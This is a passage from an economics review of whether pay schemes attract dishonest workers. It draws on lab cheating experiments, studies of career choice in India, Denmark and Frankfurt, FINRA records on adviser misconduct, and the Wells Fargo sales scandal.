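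That later rise may mean that choosing a task that allows cheating changes behavior, perhaps because people who have gone out of their way to enter it feel committed to using the opportunity. It may also reflect a subtler form of selection, in which the people who chose the silent version were those who would have cheated more in their second silent round anyway. Randomly assigning the task among people who had asked for it would help distinguish these explanations. Luck is less likely, since people who chose the silent version only because they had guessed well there should have done worse the next time.

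The other two studies did not clearly show this rise. In the second, with 501 Czech participants and twelve rolls a round, people who chose the silent version when it was free reported 8.41 correct guesses before choosing and 8.49 afterward. The evidence that choosing makes people cheat more therefore comes mainly from one experiment.

Sorting itself was more consistent. The third study recruited 1,001 English-speaking adults online and paid £1 for correctly predicting two coin tosses. Honest players succeed a quarter of the time, so if a share *q* of players always claim success, the share reporting success should be

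*q* + (1 − *q*)/4.

In the earlier silent round, 44.5 percent reported success, which makes *q* about 26 percent. *q* was 34 percent among those who later chose the silent version and 17 percent among those who chose the open one. In the final round, *q* was 43 percent among people who chose the silent version and 32 percent among people assigned to it, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.060). A single attempt per round gives less information about each person than ten or twelve attempts.

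### Why a fee left the heavier cheats

In the second study, Houdek and colleagues had each participant choose between the two versions twice, once with a fee of 25 Czech crowns (about $1.10) for the silent version and once without. About 38 percent picked the silent version when it cost money, compared with 49 percent when it was free in the first choice and 67 percent when it was free in the second.

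The fee mostly deterred people who cheated only a little. Honest guessing would give an average of six correct guesses out of twelve. Those who picked the silent version only when it was free reported an average of 6.83 or 7.80, depending on which choice came first, while the 144 people who picked it both times reported more than ten on average.

The payment rule explains why. The first correct guess earned 5 crowns, the second 10, the third 15 and so on, for a total of 105 crowns for six correct guesses. Someone with six correct guesses who claims seven gains another 35 crowns, but most of that goes to the fee. Claiming ten instead adds 170 crowns, and the fee is only about one-seventh of that. Because the fee is the same for everyone, it matters less to people who plan to cheat more heavily, while an honest player gains nothing by paying it.

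The 144 people who entered both times also reported slightly more correct guesses when they had paid, 10.48 against 10.05. This raised their average earnings by about 22 crowns, almost enough to recover the fee. Because these were the same people, the increase is behavioral change, but it is small compared with the difference of two or three guesses between them and the people the fee deterred. Houdek and colleagues compare this to occupations that require a costly license. The experiment shows how such a cost could raise the average amount of cheating per entrant, but a license that also requires training or a background check might attract different applicants.

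Telling participants that few people had wanted the silent version also failed to discourage them from picking it. Before a final free choice, some participants learned that only 30 percent of people in an earlier experiment had wanted the silent version, and 67 percent of these participants picked it. Others learned that only 25 percent had wanted the open version, and 57 percent of these participants picked the silent one. Participants may have felt that cheating did little harm if few others did it, though the experiment did not test this.

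A few people can account for much of the cheating, so it matters which cheats remain. In *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, Cadsby, Song and Tapon assigned 158 business students to one of three pay schemes. The students made words from sets of letters and reported how many were correct. The 52 students on a piece rate claimed 79 words too many in total, and one student accounted for 38 of those. If that student had gone to another employer, the total would have fallen by almost half without anyone behaving differently.

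No student in this experiment chose a pay scheme, so its comparison between schemes measures behavioral change, although Houdek and colleagues cite it as evidence that people willing to cheat prefer performance pay. When a round paid $3.60 for reaching a target of nine words and nothing for missing it, 54 percent of students over-claimed at least once. The figure was 33 percent on a piece rate of 40 cents a word and 32 percent in a tournament for the top 15 percent of scores. A student with eight words gains $3.60 by inventing a ninth under the target, compared with 40 cents on the piece rate. In the model, the same lie has a larger *b* under the target, so a target might also attract more people willing to lie, but Cadsby and colleagues did not test that.

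### Stealing from a charity fund

Most of the money that participants gained by lying in these experiments came from a research budget, and they may have felt that nobody lost by it. In *Self-Selection into Corruption*, Brassiolo, Estrada and colleagues (2020) studied cheating that took money from charities. They offered 398 students at a university in Bogotá a choice between two tasks. One was adding numbers for a fixed sum plus a payment per correct answer. The other was privately dividing a fund of 14,000 Colombian pesos (about $4.50) among five real charities for a fixed payment of 12,000 pesos. Some students received the fund in real banknotes, which they could pocket, while others received toy banknotes that stood for the same donations.

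Real money reduced the share of students choosing the charity task from about 31 percent to about 21 percent. The researchers had measured each student's honesty beforehand by asking for private reports of 40 dice rolls, with more pay for higher numbers. Students who seemed to have cheated on the dice were more likely to choose the charity task when the notes were real, while the more honest students were less likely to.

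The simple model does not predict that honest students would leave. The charity task paid an honest person the same whether the notes were real or not, so she had no financial reason to avoid the real ones. Brassiolo and colleagues suggest that honest people value their reputation or dislike being part of a corrupt setting. If so, an opportunity to steal works like a pay cut for them, and an employer may lose honest applicants even when its legitimate pay matches that of other employers.

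Seven in ten of the students who chose the charity task with real notes kept some of the money, and 45 percent of the fund disappeared, compared with less than 4 percent when the notes were toys. To find out why, Brassiolo and colleagues told a third group that the notes would be toys, then gave real ones to the students who had chosen the charity task. As in the Rwandan teaching experiment, changing the terms after people had chosen let the researchers measure selection and behavioral change separately.

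The 2020 working paper attributes most of the theft to selection and almost none to behavioral change. With about 130 students in each group and between a fifth and a third of them picking the charity task, each comparison involves only a few dozen people. The abstract of the article published in 2021, as listed in the AEA RCT Registry (a public register of economists' experiments), keeps the finding about who chose the task but omits the claim that selection was the main cause of theft. The claim is best read as preliminary. It is also specific to people who had volunteered to give money to charity, who may be unusually reluctant to steal it.

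### Small stakes and student volunteers

The sums in these experiments were small, from £1 for predicting two coin tosses to a possible 40 Australian dollars for a round of the Queensland tournament. Larger sums could increase cheating but reduce the effect of selection. In the worked example, raising the bonus from 4 to 8 raises cheating under random assignment from 40 to 80 percent. With free choice, everyone with a lying cost of 7 or less now joins, and all of them cheat, as before. Selection therefore adds 20 percentage points instead of 60, because a large enough bonus would tempt most people, whether they chose the job or were assigned to it. Selection would still matter at higher stakes if half the population would not lie for any realistic sum. The Munich estimates might suggest this, but they only show that these people would not lie for €12.

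Small stakes can also make sorting harder to detect. Someone choosing how to earn £1 has little reason to think about which version of the task suits her. Houdek and colleagues suggest this is one reason a personality measure of honesty predicted choices in their first two studies but not in the third. A job applicant has much more reason to consider how she would earn a commission. She also has more to lose, since an employer can audit her claims, dismiss her or call the police. None of the experiments punished lying, so we cannot tell from them whether a cheatable job attracts dishonest people or people who are merely unafraid of getting caught.

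Most participants were students, except in the online study. The students were similar in age and education, and many studied economics or business, including 62 percent of those in Queensland. Sorting within such a narrow group may differ from sorting among adults with families, debts and job offers. The students could also change tasks far more easily than an employee can change jobs. Their choices show that people who have cheated often prefer a setting where they can cheat again, but not whether dishonest people end up in careers such as public service or finance.

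## Who enters public service and finance

Researchers have tested whether honesty affects which careers people enter by giving students a game in which they could cheat and asking them where they want to work. Two such studies, in India and Denmark, used similar games and got opposite results.

### Dice in Bangalore and Copenhagen

Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, recruited 669 final-year students at seven universities in Bangalore, most of them in commerce courses that can lead to either government or business. Each student privately rolled a die 42 times and recorded the results, earning half a rupee per point, up to 126 rupees (about $2.80). Nobody could prove that a student had lied about any one roll. But 42 honest rolls total 147 points on average and reach 173 or more only about once in a hundred attempts, while 34 percent of the students reported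 at least 173.

A student's total is therefore a rough measure of cheating. In the sample, 43 percent of students wanted a government job, and those with higher totals were more likely to want one. A total one standard deviation higher was associated with a 4.2 percentage point higher probability of wanting a government job. Students above the median were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want one than those below it, though this estimate is only weakly significant. Hanna and Wang (2017) reported the same pattern in the published article.

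This changes the pool of would-be officials only slightly. If half of all students score above the median, a gap of 6.3 points means high scorers make up about 54 percent of those who want government jobs. The true link between cheating and wanting a government job is probably stronger, because some high scorers are honest people who rolled well and some cheats rolled badly.

In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018) gave a similar game to 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. Graduates in these fields divide almost evenly between the public and private sectors. In each of 40 rounds, the student thought of a number from 1 to 6, watched a die roll on the screen and then reported the number she had thought of. She earned 2 kroner (33 cents) if the number she reported matched the roll.

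The calculation works like the one for Houdek and colleagues' coin tosses, but 40 rounds per student allow a separate estimate for each one. The cheating rate is the share of rounds in which a student claims a match whatever she really guessed. Since honest guesses match one time in six, a student who reports *Y* matches has an

estimated cheating rate = (6/5) × (*Y*/40 − 1/6).

Someone who reports 20 matches gets an estimate of 40 percent. Luck makes individual estimates too high or too low, and an unlucky honest student can even get a negative one. These errors tend to cancel when Barfort and colleagues average over many students.

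The Danish students cheated 42 percent of the time on average. Those who ranked public administration among their top two of eight kinds of job cheated 36 percent of the time, and the others 46 percent. Four other measures of interest in public service showed the same pattern. Of the students who almost never cheated, 53 percent preferred public service, compared with just under 40 percent of those who cheated about a third of the time and about 35 percent of those who cheated half the time or more.

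Denmark regularly ranks as one of the least corrupt countries in the world, but this selection can explain only part of that. Recruits hired at random from all these students would cheat 42 percent of the time in the game. The students drawn to public administration still cheated 36 percent of the time, so something else must keep Danish officials honest. It may be supervision, or people may find it much harder to take a bribe than to lie about a die.

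Hanna and Wang tested whether dice totals were related to conduct at work. They gave the task to 165 government nurses, with candy as the reward. Over the previous two years, inspectors had made unannounced visits to the health centers and found the nurses present only about half the time. Nurses with above-median dice totals were 7.5 percentage points less likely to be present. A nurse's total was unrelated to the attendance of the doctor at the same center, so the link does not simply reflect badly run centers.

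However, the nurses rolled the dice after years in government, and may have become less honest there. Those with longer government service had somewhat higher totals, although those who had spent longer at their current center had lower ones. The results therefore support the dice task as a measure of rule-breaking, but they don't show that the absent nurses were dishonest when they joined.

### What pay has to do with it

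Hanna and Wang did not vary pay, but it plays a part in their model of who applies. The government pays a wage *k* that does not depend on ability, while private employers pay *f*(*A*), which rises with ability *A*. A person prefers the government job if

*k* + *g*(*P*, *C*) > *f*(*A*),

where *g* is the extra value of that job to someone with public spirit *P* and a propensity for corruption *C*. An able person gives up a high private wage, so she applies only if *g* is large, which means that she is unusually public-spirited, unusually corrupt or both. An entrance exam that picks the ablest applicants could therefore pick the most corrupt ones too. This need not happen if able people also find it easier to prepare for the exam. In the data, the link between dice totals and job preferences was no stronger among able students, so screening for ability would probably neither help nor hurt.

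Barfort and colleagues varied pay only hypothetically, asking each student to choose between her preferred public job and her preferred private job at nine different pay gaps. Private employers actually paid new graduates in these fields about 5,000 kroner ($833) a month more than public ones. At that gap, students who chose the private job cheated 9 percentage points more than those who chose the public job. When the private job paid 20,000 kroner more, the difference was 12 points. The difference shrank as public pay rose, and it reversed once the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner more.

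Some of this shrinkage would occur regardless of the students' motives. Higher public pay draws more of them into the public sector, and a group that includes nearly everyone is about as honest as the average student. The reversal is more informative because it means the students who still turned down the better-paid public job were more honest than those who took it. But few students turned it down when the pay gap was very large, so those estimates are imprecise.

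The students' motives fit the idea that money draws less honest people away from public service. Those who ranked the wage among the two most important of five job features cheated 8 points more than the others and were 20 points less likely to prefer public administration. Students who donated more of a small sum they were given to charity cheated less and were more likely to prefer public administration. Adjusting for these two measures reduced the 10-point difference in cheating by 30 percent. The remaining difference may have other causes, or two simple measures may not fully capture the students' motives.

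Barfort and colleagues conclude that higher public salaries would attract more dishonest candidates in Denmark. They do not recommend that corrupt countries cut salaries, because a well-paid official has more to lose if she is fired for corruption. A raise could therefore attract less honest applicants while improving the conduct of officials already in the job.

### Why the direction can differ

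In the lying-cost model, a government job attracts cheats if it offers them a larger illicit gain or better pay than the alternatives. India and Denmark probably differ in both respects. Hanna and Wang assume that corruption pays better in Indian government than in Indian business. Danish officials rarely take bribes and earn less than they could in the private sector, whereas public employees in many developing countries earn more. The Danish students' answers suggest that pay alone could reverse who chooses public service, since the less honest among the same students were more drawn to it when it paid enough.

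Whether cheats apply for the bribes or for the salary affects what a government should do. If they apply for the bribes, better auditing would discourage some of them from applying. If the salary attracts people who care a lot about money, and such people also cheat more, they will keep applying after the audits begin.

Generous Danish students tended to prefer public service, but in Bangalore, students who kept more of a sum they could have given to charity were more likely to want a government job. Students in the two places may therefore have had quite different government jobs in mind.

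A sector's reputation could sustain either pattern, because honest people may seek out honest offices and help keep them honest. Barfort and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it, since all their students were considering the same Danish public sector.

Two countries are too few to show how much each of these differences matters. The game itself is probably not the reason, because cheating was related to other traits in much the same way in both sets of data. A study of 60 Indonesian students by Vivi Alatas and colleagues found no link between bribery in a laboratory game and wanting a public job, but the game was explicitly about corruption, which may have made participants cautious.

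Both studies rely mainly on the careers students said they wanted. Barfort and colleagues later traced the jobs of 155 of their students who had graduated and started work by the end of 2017. The difference in cheating between those in public service and the rest was about as large as before, but the sample was too small for it to be statistically significant.

### From a Frankfurt classroom to a job in finance

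A study in Frankfurt provides better evidence on actual careers, though it measured trustworthiness instead of cheating. *Trustworthiness in the Financial Industry* (Gill, Heinz and colleagues, 2020) began in 2013 with 265 business and economics students at Goethe University. The students rated from 1 to 7 how well they could imagine working in each of 14 industries, then played a trust game in which the first player receives €8 and can send any part of it to a second player. The experimenters triple the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. Each student played both roles and stated how much she would return for every amount she might receive. The study measured trustworthiness as the average share returned.

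More than six years later, the researchers contacted the students again. They obtained the career details of 221 who had finished their studies and found a first permanent job, 75 of them in finance.

| Interest in finance in 2013 | First permanent job | Students | Average share returned in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Finance | 75 | 14.8% |
| Any | Elsewhere | 146 | 22.7% |
| Highest (7 out of 7) | Finance | 46 | 11.7% |
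| Highest (7 out of 7) | Elsewhere | 37 | 20.8% |
| Low (1 to 4) | Elsewhere | 52 | 26.4% |

The experimenters tripled the money sent, so a sender broke even if the other player returned a third of it. For each euro sent, future finance employees returned about 44 cents and the others about 68, so senders lost money on average with both groups. The difference between the groups remained after Gill and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and cognitive ability. This suggests that the future finance employees were less trustworthy, but they were not clearly less trusting, since the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they sent as first players.

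Most of the difference comes from the students who had been keenest on finance and then found jobs there. Judging by the table, the other 29 who started in finance had returned about 20 percent, not far below the average for those who went elsewhere. An average of three years after their first jobs began, fewer than 4 percent of the 221 had moved into or out of finance.

The final version of the study, published in 2023 as *Social Preferences of Young Professionals and the Financial Industry*, reaches the same conclusions. It also reports that students eager to work in finance were less willing to cooperate than those with other plans.

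### Whether employers screened anyone out

Employers could have offset this pattern by turning away the least trustworthy applicants. The table gives no sign that they did, since the keen students who entered finance had returned little more than half as much as those who did not. This difference doesn't show that banks prefer untrustworthy people, because some of the 37 keen students who went elsewhere may have lost interest in finance or found something they liked better. Even the keenest students sent, on average, only 38 percent of their job applications to financial firms.

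An earlier paper on the 2013 data, Gill, Heinz and Schumacher's *Trust, Trustworthiness and Selection into the Financial Industry* (2014), examined screening more directly by comparing two groups of students with a high interest in finance. One group had already worked in the industry, while the other had applied for jobs there but had no work experience in it. The two groups were equally trustworthy, so firms do not seem to have favored the more trustworthy applicants. A possible reason, based on interviews with human resource managers at financial companies in Frankfurt, is that trustworthiness mattered little in hiring compared with analytical skill, communication and teamwork, which are easier to test in an interview.

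In the same paper, Gill and colleagues found no evidence that experience in finance made students less trustworthy. Students who had worked in finance, for instance as interns, returned 25 percent less than those who had not. But among students with no experience in finance, those who wanted to work there already returned less than the others, and more experience was not associated with lower returns. These findings cover only work that students do before graduating, so they do not rule out an effect of ten years in a bank where bonuses depend on sales.

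### Finance professionals compared with other workers

Studies of people already working in finance cover those longer careers, but they cannot easily separate selection from behavioral change. *Economic Preferences and Personality Traits Among Finance Professionals and the General Population* (Holmén, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2023) compared 298 Swedish analysts, investment advisers, traders, fund managers and brokers with 395 people from the rest of the working population. The finance professionals were less trustworthy, more selfish, more competitive and more willing to take risks. They also scored higher on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others).

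Much of this was because the finance professionals were more often male, better educated and much better paid. After Holmén and colleagues adjusted for gender, age, income and education, the finance professionals were still less trustworthy and more competitive, and slightly higher in risk tolerance and psychopathy, but the other differences disappeared. The adjustment for income is debatable, because working in finance is one reason these people earn so much.

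The researchers also asked 205 people with hiring experience in the industry to explain the remaining differences. For trustworthiness, they thought that applicants' choices, employers' choices and industry norms all played at least some part. These informed opinions do not show how much each factor contributes. Experiments that remind bankers of their profession test the influence of norms more directly.

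### From occupations to pay schemes

The evidence that finance attracts less trustworthy people is stronger than the evidence that it attracts rule-breakers. A person who keeps the money in a trust game breaks no rule, and Gill, Heinz and Schumacher acknowledge that some readers may prefer to call such a person selfish. Selfishness may still matter in finance, where an adviser often knows more than the client and can profit from the difference, but a selfish adviser may stay within the rules. Holmén and colleagues gave their participants a cheating task as well as a trust game, but their summary does not list cheating among the differences.

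None of these studies isolates an incentive scheme either. Finance differs from other industries in average pay, prestige, hours and type of work, as well as in bonuses. Government jobs differ from private ones in security and purpose. A student may choose one of these careers without thinking about how the employer will calculate her pay.

The argument that people sort by pay scheme needs both these findings and the laboratory experiments. The Danish study suggests that less honest people care more about money and go where pay is higher. This concerns the level of pay, so a high fixed salary would attract them just as a large commission would. A commission has an added appeal for people who expect to inflate the count it is based on, and the Queensland students' choices fit this. Applying the argument to careers assumes that job applicants know in advance how easily they could cheat and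 give this some weight against everything else a job offers.

To test whether commissions attract dishonest applicants, field experiments could vary the pay in job advertisements, as the one in Rwanda did, and give every applicant a dice game to measure honesty. The commission and the salary should be worth the same to an honest worker, so that the commission pays more only to someone who plans to cheat. Researchers have used recruitment experiments in Mexico and Zambia to study who applies for public posts, but Hanna and Wang point out that this work did not address honesty.

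## Who is dismissed, who leaves and who advances

The mix of staff keeps changing after hiring, as the employer dismisses some people, others resign and a few win promotion. Each of these filters the staff, and what the employer can observe largely determines who stays and who advances.

An employer that dismisses people for misconduct has to catch them first, so those who remain are either honest or good at hiding what they do, unless a manager has chosen to overlook it. If the employer dismisses people for poor results, it looks only at reported figures, and those who report high ones keep their jobs, whether through skill, luck or forgery. When someone resigns, the employer knows only whatever reason the person gives. Those who stay prefer the job to their alternatives, and they include people who earn extra by cheating and people who don't mind working beside them. Promotion usually depends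 on reported results too, but employers promote from the top of the list, where forged sales can make the most difference.

### How a sales target keeps forgers

Suppose a company has 100 salespeople, 20 of whom forge contracts. In a year, each person makes between 1 and 10 real sales, with every number equally likely, and the forgers each add three false ones. The company dismisses anyone who reports two sales or fewer. This removes a fifth of the honest staff, or 16 people, but no forgers, because every forger reports at least four sales. Audits catch one forger in ten, so the company also dismisses two forgers.

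If *p* is the forgers' share of staff, *s* the fraction of forgers who survive the year and *t* the fraction of honest people who do, then

forgers' share of the survivors = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*t*).

Here *p* is 0.2, *s* is 0.9 and *t* is 0.8, so the share rises to about 22 percent. It rises whenever *s* is larger than *t*, even if nobody at the company wants to keep forgers and nobody's conduct changes. If a fifth of the applicants who fill vacancies are forgers, and luck in one year doesn't carry over to the next, the share eventually settles at a third. To hold it at a fifth, the audits would have to catch one in five forgers every year, the same rate at which honest people lose their jobs for missing the target.

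The effect on promotion is stronger. If the company promotes everyone who reports 11 sales or more, it promotes only the six forgers who made at least eight real sales. It passes over 16 honest colleagues who made nine or ten real sales. The promotions still look reasonable because the six forgers are good at selling.

The example assumes that the company can't tell a forged sale from a real one, and that it acts on misconduct when it finds it. Records of American financial advisers show how often employers act on the misconduct they find.

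### What happens to advisers with misconduct records

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that oversees American brokers, publishes each adviser's job history, customer disputes and disciplinary actions. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used these records to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. They counted six of FINRA's 23 kinds of disclosure as misconduct, including final rulings by a regulator and disputes that ended in a payment to the customer. They left out complaints that were denied or withdrawn.

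About 7 percent of advisers had a misconduct record. In any one year, about 0.6 percent of all advisers committed new misconduct, compared with about 3 percent of those who already had a record, or five times the rate. The estimate compares advisers with colleagues at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year. Of the advisers with a record, 38 percent had more than one offense, but Egan and colleagues calculate that chance alone would produce about 2 percent. Malpractice cases among doctors are about as common in a given year as misconduct among advisers, but over a career they involve more than half of all doctors.

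Such persistence would occur if some people are lastingly more willing to break rules. It could also occur if a first offense makes the next one easier, or if some advisers in an office have clients who are easier to cheat. Whatever the reason, an employer that dismissed everyone with a record would remove people who are much more likely than average to offend again.

| Outcome by the following year | Advisers with new misconduct | Other advisers |
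|---|---|---|
| Left their employer | 48% | 19% |
| Found another adviser job within a year, among those who left | 44% | 52% |
| Left the industry | 27% | 9% |

Employers appear fairly strict, but the industry as a whole is much less so. Almost three quarters of offenders were still working as advisers a year later. The records don't show whether the adviser or the employer decided on a departure. One of the six kinds of misconduct is leaving an employer after allegations, so part of the 48 percent departure rate is true by definition. Still, advisers whose offenses led to larger settlements were more likely to leave, by about 10 percentage points at the 75th percentile compared with the 25th.

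Compared with colleagues who left the same firm at the same time, offenders who were rehired moved to smaller firms that paid nearly $15,000 a year less and already employed more people with records. Those firms also punished new offenses less. At firms where about a fifth of advisers had a record, an adviser who committed new misconduct was only 2 percentage points more likely to leave than a colleague who had not. Egan and colleagues call this pattern "matching on misconduct". To check that the pattern did not depend on who had chosen to change jobs, they looked at firms that had closed, where everyone needed a new employer, and found similar results.

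The researchers suggest that tolerant firms survive by specializing in customers who don't know that the records exist or can't interpret them. Misconduct was more common at firms serving ordinary households, and in counties with more retirees and fewer college graduates. This evidence is indirect, since older and wealthier customers may just have more money to lose, and the researchers say it is not conclusive.

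Dismissal can therefore improve one firm's staff and worsen another's, if a tolerant firm hires the offender a strict firm dismissed. The industry's average changes only if he stops advising altogether.

### Leaving the regulator but not the business

Some of the 27 percent who left the industry may still have been selling financial products, because FINRA's records do not cover everyone who sells them. State regulators oversee insurance agents, and either the states or the federal Securities and Exchange Commission oversee some investment advisers. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2025) combined these registers in *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors*. About 457,000 people gave up their FINRA registration between 2012 and 2022 and did not return, and 26.5 percent of them were registered with another financial regulator.

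Misconduct made such moves much more likely for brokers who also held another registration. In the year after a serious offense, brokers with no other registration were 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points more likely than usual to leave FINRA, while those who also had an insurance registration were almost 36 points more likely. FINRA barred one broker in 2008, alleging that he had sent clients false account statements after losing their money, but in 2022 he still held five kinds of insurance license in Florida.

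Of the former brokers working in insurance, 92 percent had licenses to sell annuities, retirement products with some of the same risks and high commissions as the investments brokers sell. Fewer than 15 percent could sell products such as home or car insurance, where they might do little harm. Those with a history of misconduct also continued to offend at higher rates. Brokers were more likely to move to insurance in states where the insurance regulator had a small budget and imposed few fines, which suggests that they choose their regulator partly by how closely it watches them.

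In 2018 and 2019, FINRA proposed rules that would make it costly for firms to employ brokers with long disciplinary records. Honigsberg and colleagues compared the targeted brokers with similar brokers at the same firm and in the same county. The targeted brokers became significantly more likely to leave FINRA, as the rules intended. But 98 percent of those who left were registered to sell insurance when the researchers traced them, so the rules would have looked successful to a regulator that checked only its own register.

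### Why honest advisers resign

An honest adviser can leave her firm instead of waiting for it to deal with offenders. In their 2026 article *Misconduct and Market Implications of Honest Advisers’ Decisions*, Gelman and Shoham examined how often this happened between 2004 and 2019. They define honest advisers as those with no misconduct record, which includes people who cheat without getting caught.

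After a year with misconduct at their firm, 17.8 percent of honest advisers left, compared with 15.3 percent otherwise. Among advisers with a record, the figures were 11.2 and 10.9 percent. Gelman and Shoham then compared each adviser with herself in other years, adjusting for the firm, the county and the year. They measured a firm's misconduct as the number of cases in a year divided by the number of advisers. When that rate rose by one percentage point, the chance of leaving rose by 0.476 points more for honest advisers than for the others. A standard deviation of the rate is 5.15 points, and 16.8 percent of advisers leave in an average year, so a rise of one standard deviation has an extra effect on honest advisers of

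0.476 × 5.15 / 16.8 = 14.6 percent of the average rate of leaving.

With stricter controls, which compare advisers at the same firm in the same county and year, the figure is 11.8 percent.

However, a rise of one standard deviation is very large compared with the average firm's rate of 0.79 cases a year per 100 advisers. The large spread probably comes from small firms, since a single case at a firm of two advisers gives a rate of 50 percent. If a firm goes from one case per 100 advisers to two, the extra effect is less than half a percentage point.

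Gelman and Shoham believe that honest advisers leave to protect their reputations. An adviser who changes firms can take many of her clients with her, so her reputation is worth money, and clients who hear about a fraud at her firm may stop trusting her too. If this is right, advisers should leave more often when clients are likely to hear about the misconduct and care about it.

That is mostly what the researchers found. Misconduct within the same firm and county had an effect about 50 percent larger than firmwide misconduct. Cases involving longer-serving advisers, who tend to be better known, had a larger effect than those involving newer ones. The response was weaker in counties with many retirees, whom the researchers treat as less likely to notice or understand misconduct. It was stronger once a firm had joined the Broker Protocol, an agreement that lets departing advisers take clients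 with them without a lawsuit. News coverage also seemed to matter, but that estimate is only weakly significant.

Nobody measured reputation directly, and honest people may dislike working with cheats. That may also be why the honest students in Bogotá avoided the charity task. Dislike would also explain why nearby cases matter more, and the Broker Protocol makes it easier to leave for any reason. The result for retirees is harder to explain by dislike, and so is the finding that honest advisers also left offices with no misconduct of their own when the firm had cases elsewhere. Reputation is therefore a plausible explanation, though probably not the only one.

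How the employer treats the offender also affects who else leaves. Misconduct increased departures among honest advisers almost three times as much when the offender kept his job as when he left. A firm that overlooks an offense because the offender brings in money may lose honest colleagues.

### Which firms the leavers join

The honest advisers who moved after misconduct went to firms with slightly less of it. The average yearly rate was 0.61 percent at their old firms and 0.58 percent at their new ones. The difference was larger when measured for each firm within the adviser's county, where the rate fell from 0.88 to 0.64 percent. They seem to have chosen a better office more than a better company. Their choices are also evidence against the idea that many were undetected cheats fleeing closer supervision, who would have had reason to look for a more tolerant firm.

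The formula from the sales example can be used to estimate roughly how these departures change the mix of advisers at the firm. If a tenth of its advisers have records, their share among those who stay rises to 10.7 percent at the leaving rates seen after misconduct. At the rates for a year without misconduct, it would still rise to 10.5 percent, because advisers with records change jobs less often anyway. Gelman and Shoham suggest that other firms are reluctant to hire them. Misconduct therefore adds about a quarter of a percentage point a year to that share, although the effect could build up if a firm has repeated cases.

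Offenders' own departure has the opposite effect, but estimates of how often they leave differ. Gelman and Shoham report that 24 percent of advisers who had committed misconduct in the current year left, half the share that Egan and colleagues found using the same six categories.

Tolerant firms can also fill the vacancies with people whom other firms reject. In counties where the share of honest advisers leaving after misconduct was one standard deviation higher, the share of advisers with records whom tolerant firms hired was 6.9 percent higher than average. Along with demand from unsuspecting customers, this would help explain how firms come to specialize. But the study counts a firm as tolerant if it had even one case anywhere that year. At the usual rate of 0.6 percent, a firm with 1,000 advisers would have about six cases, so nearly every large firm counts as tolerant, however strict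 it is.

### Customer disputes among advisers who reach the top

FINRA's records do not include promotions, but the annual rankings of successful advisers in the financial magazine *Barron's* offer a partial substitute. Honda (2025), in *Career Incentives, Risk-Taking, and Sorting Dynamics*, matched these rankings with FINRA's records for 2000 to 2018. He compared advisers who would later be ranked with others who had the same experience and licenses and worked at the same firm in the same place and year.

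In their first five years in the industry, the future stars and their peers had about the same number of customer disputes. In the next five, the future stars had about seven times as many. Most of the excess came from disputes that ended without a settlement, for instance because the customer withdrew the complaint or it was denied. Egan and colleagues would not have counted these as misconduct. Over the whole period before they were ranked, the future stars were about 2.5 times as likely as their peers to have a dispute that ended in a settlement.

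A settled dispute or a regulator's penalty raised an ordinary adviser's chance of leaving the firm by at least half, but future stars were over 50 percent less likely than their peers to leave after such an event. The employer presumably knew about the problem and kept the adviser anyway, so selecting people by results can favor known offenders as well as undetected ones. This protection largely disappeared once an adviser was ranked, perhaps because a public figure's offenses attract more attention.

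Honda reads the disputes as a sign that ambitious advisers take more risks to get ahead. In an earlier version, *Career Concerns, Risk-Taking, and Upward Mobility in the Financial Services Industry* (Honda, 2020), he raised a simpler possibility, that an adviser with more clients has more people who might complain. The comparison does not adjust for the number of clients. Even if the future stars did take more risks, the comparison cannot show that risk-taking helped them, because it starts with people who succeeded, and others may have taken the same risks and lost their careers. Testing whether it helped would require following risk-takers and cautious advisers from the start and comparing how many of each reached the top.

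If people with a lasting taste for breaking rules were rising to the top, one might expect them to have more disputes from the beginning. The gap in disputes opens only after five years, which fits a change in conduct, or a growing list of clients, at least as well as it fits selection.

None of these studies of advisers varies the pay scheme. They follow people with and without records under whatever terms their firms offered. Egan and colleagues did compare firms by how they charge customers, but a customer's fee is not an adviser's pay, and the firms had chosen their own fees. The studies show that rule-breakers differ from other people in how often they are dismissed, resign and succeed, but they don't show whether a commission or a sales target makes those differences larger.

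### Sales goals at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, is closer to the hypothetical sales company because its branch employees worked under sales goals. In 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to settle investigations into its sales practices. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*, those practices had pushed thousands of workers to open as many as 2.1 million accounts without customers' permission.

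The bank's independent directors then commissioned an inquiry from a law firm, which conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. In Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), the directors blamed a high-pressure sales culture and the head of the retail division, as Financial Advisor's *Best Banker in America Blamed for Wells Fargo Sales Scandal* describes. They were describing behavioral change, and the large number of employees involved makes that explanation believable. But the directors were judging a bank they had overseen, and some faced calls for their removal, so they had an interest in where the blame fell.

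The clearest sign of selection is the number of dismissals. Wells Fargo fired 5,300 employees over five years in connection with its sales practices, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*, and the board says it learned of this total only when the authorities announced the penalty. The problem continued for years while the bank was dismissing offenders, but that does not show whether selection or behavioral change was producing new ones.

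A sales goal can produce rule-breakers through both behavioral change and selection if people who miss it can lose their jobs or their chances of promotion. The threat puts pressure on all employees, and a teller who has never broken a rule may open a false account to avoid dismissal. Actual dismissals change who is employed, because they remove honest people who missed the goal and spare those who met it with false accounts. The bank's dismissals for false accounts would have countered this selection, but only to the extent that it caught the people responsible. Whether rule-breakers became a larger share of the staff would depend on whether they or honest employees were dismissed at a higher rate, as in the example of the 100 salespeople.

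Interviews are a reasonable way to learn about pressure, since employees can describe the threats they faced. They are less useful for showing selection, because nobody in a branch sees how the whole workforce is changing. Personnel files would be more useful. They could show whether long-serving employees began opening false accounts when their goals rose, which would be behavioral change. They could also show whether employees who opened false accounts stayed and became managers while honest ones missed their goals and left, which would be selection.

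## How the same people change when the incentives change

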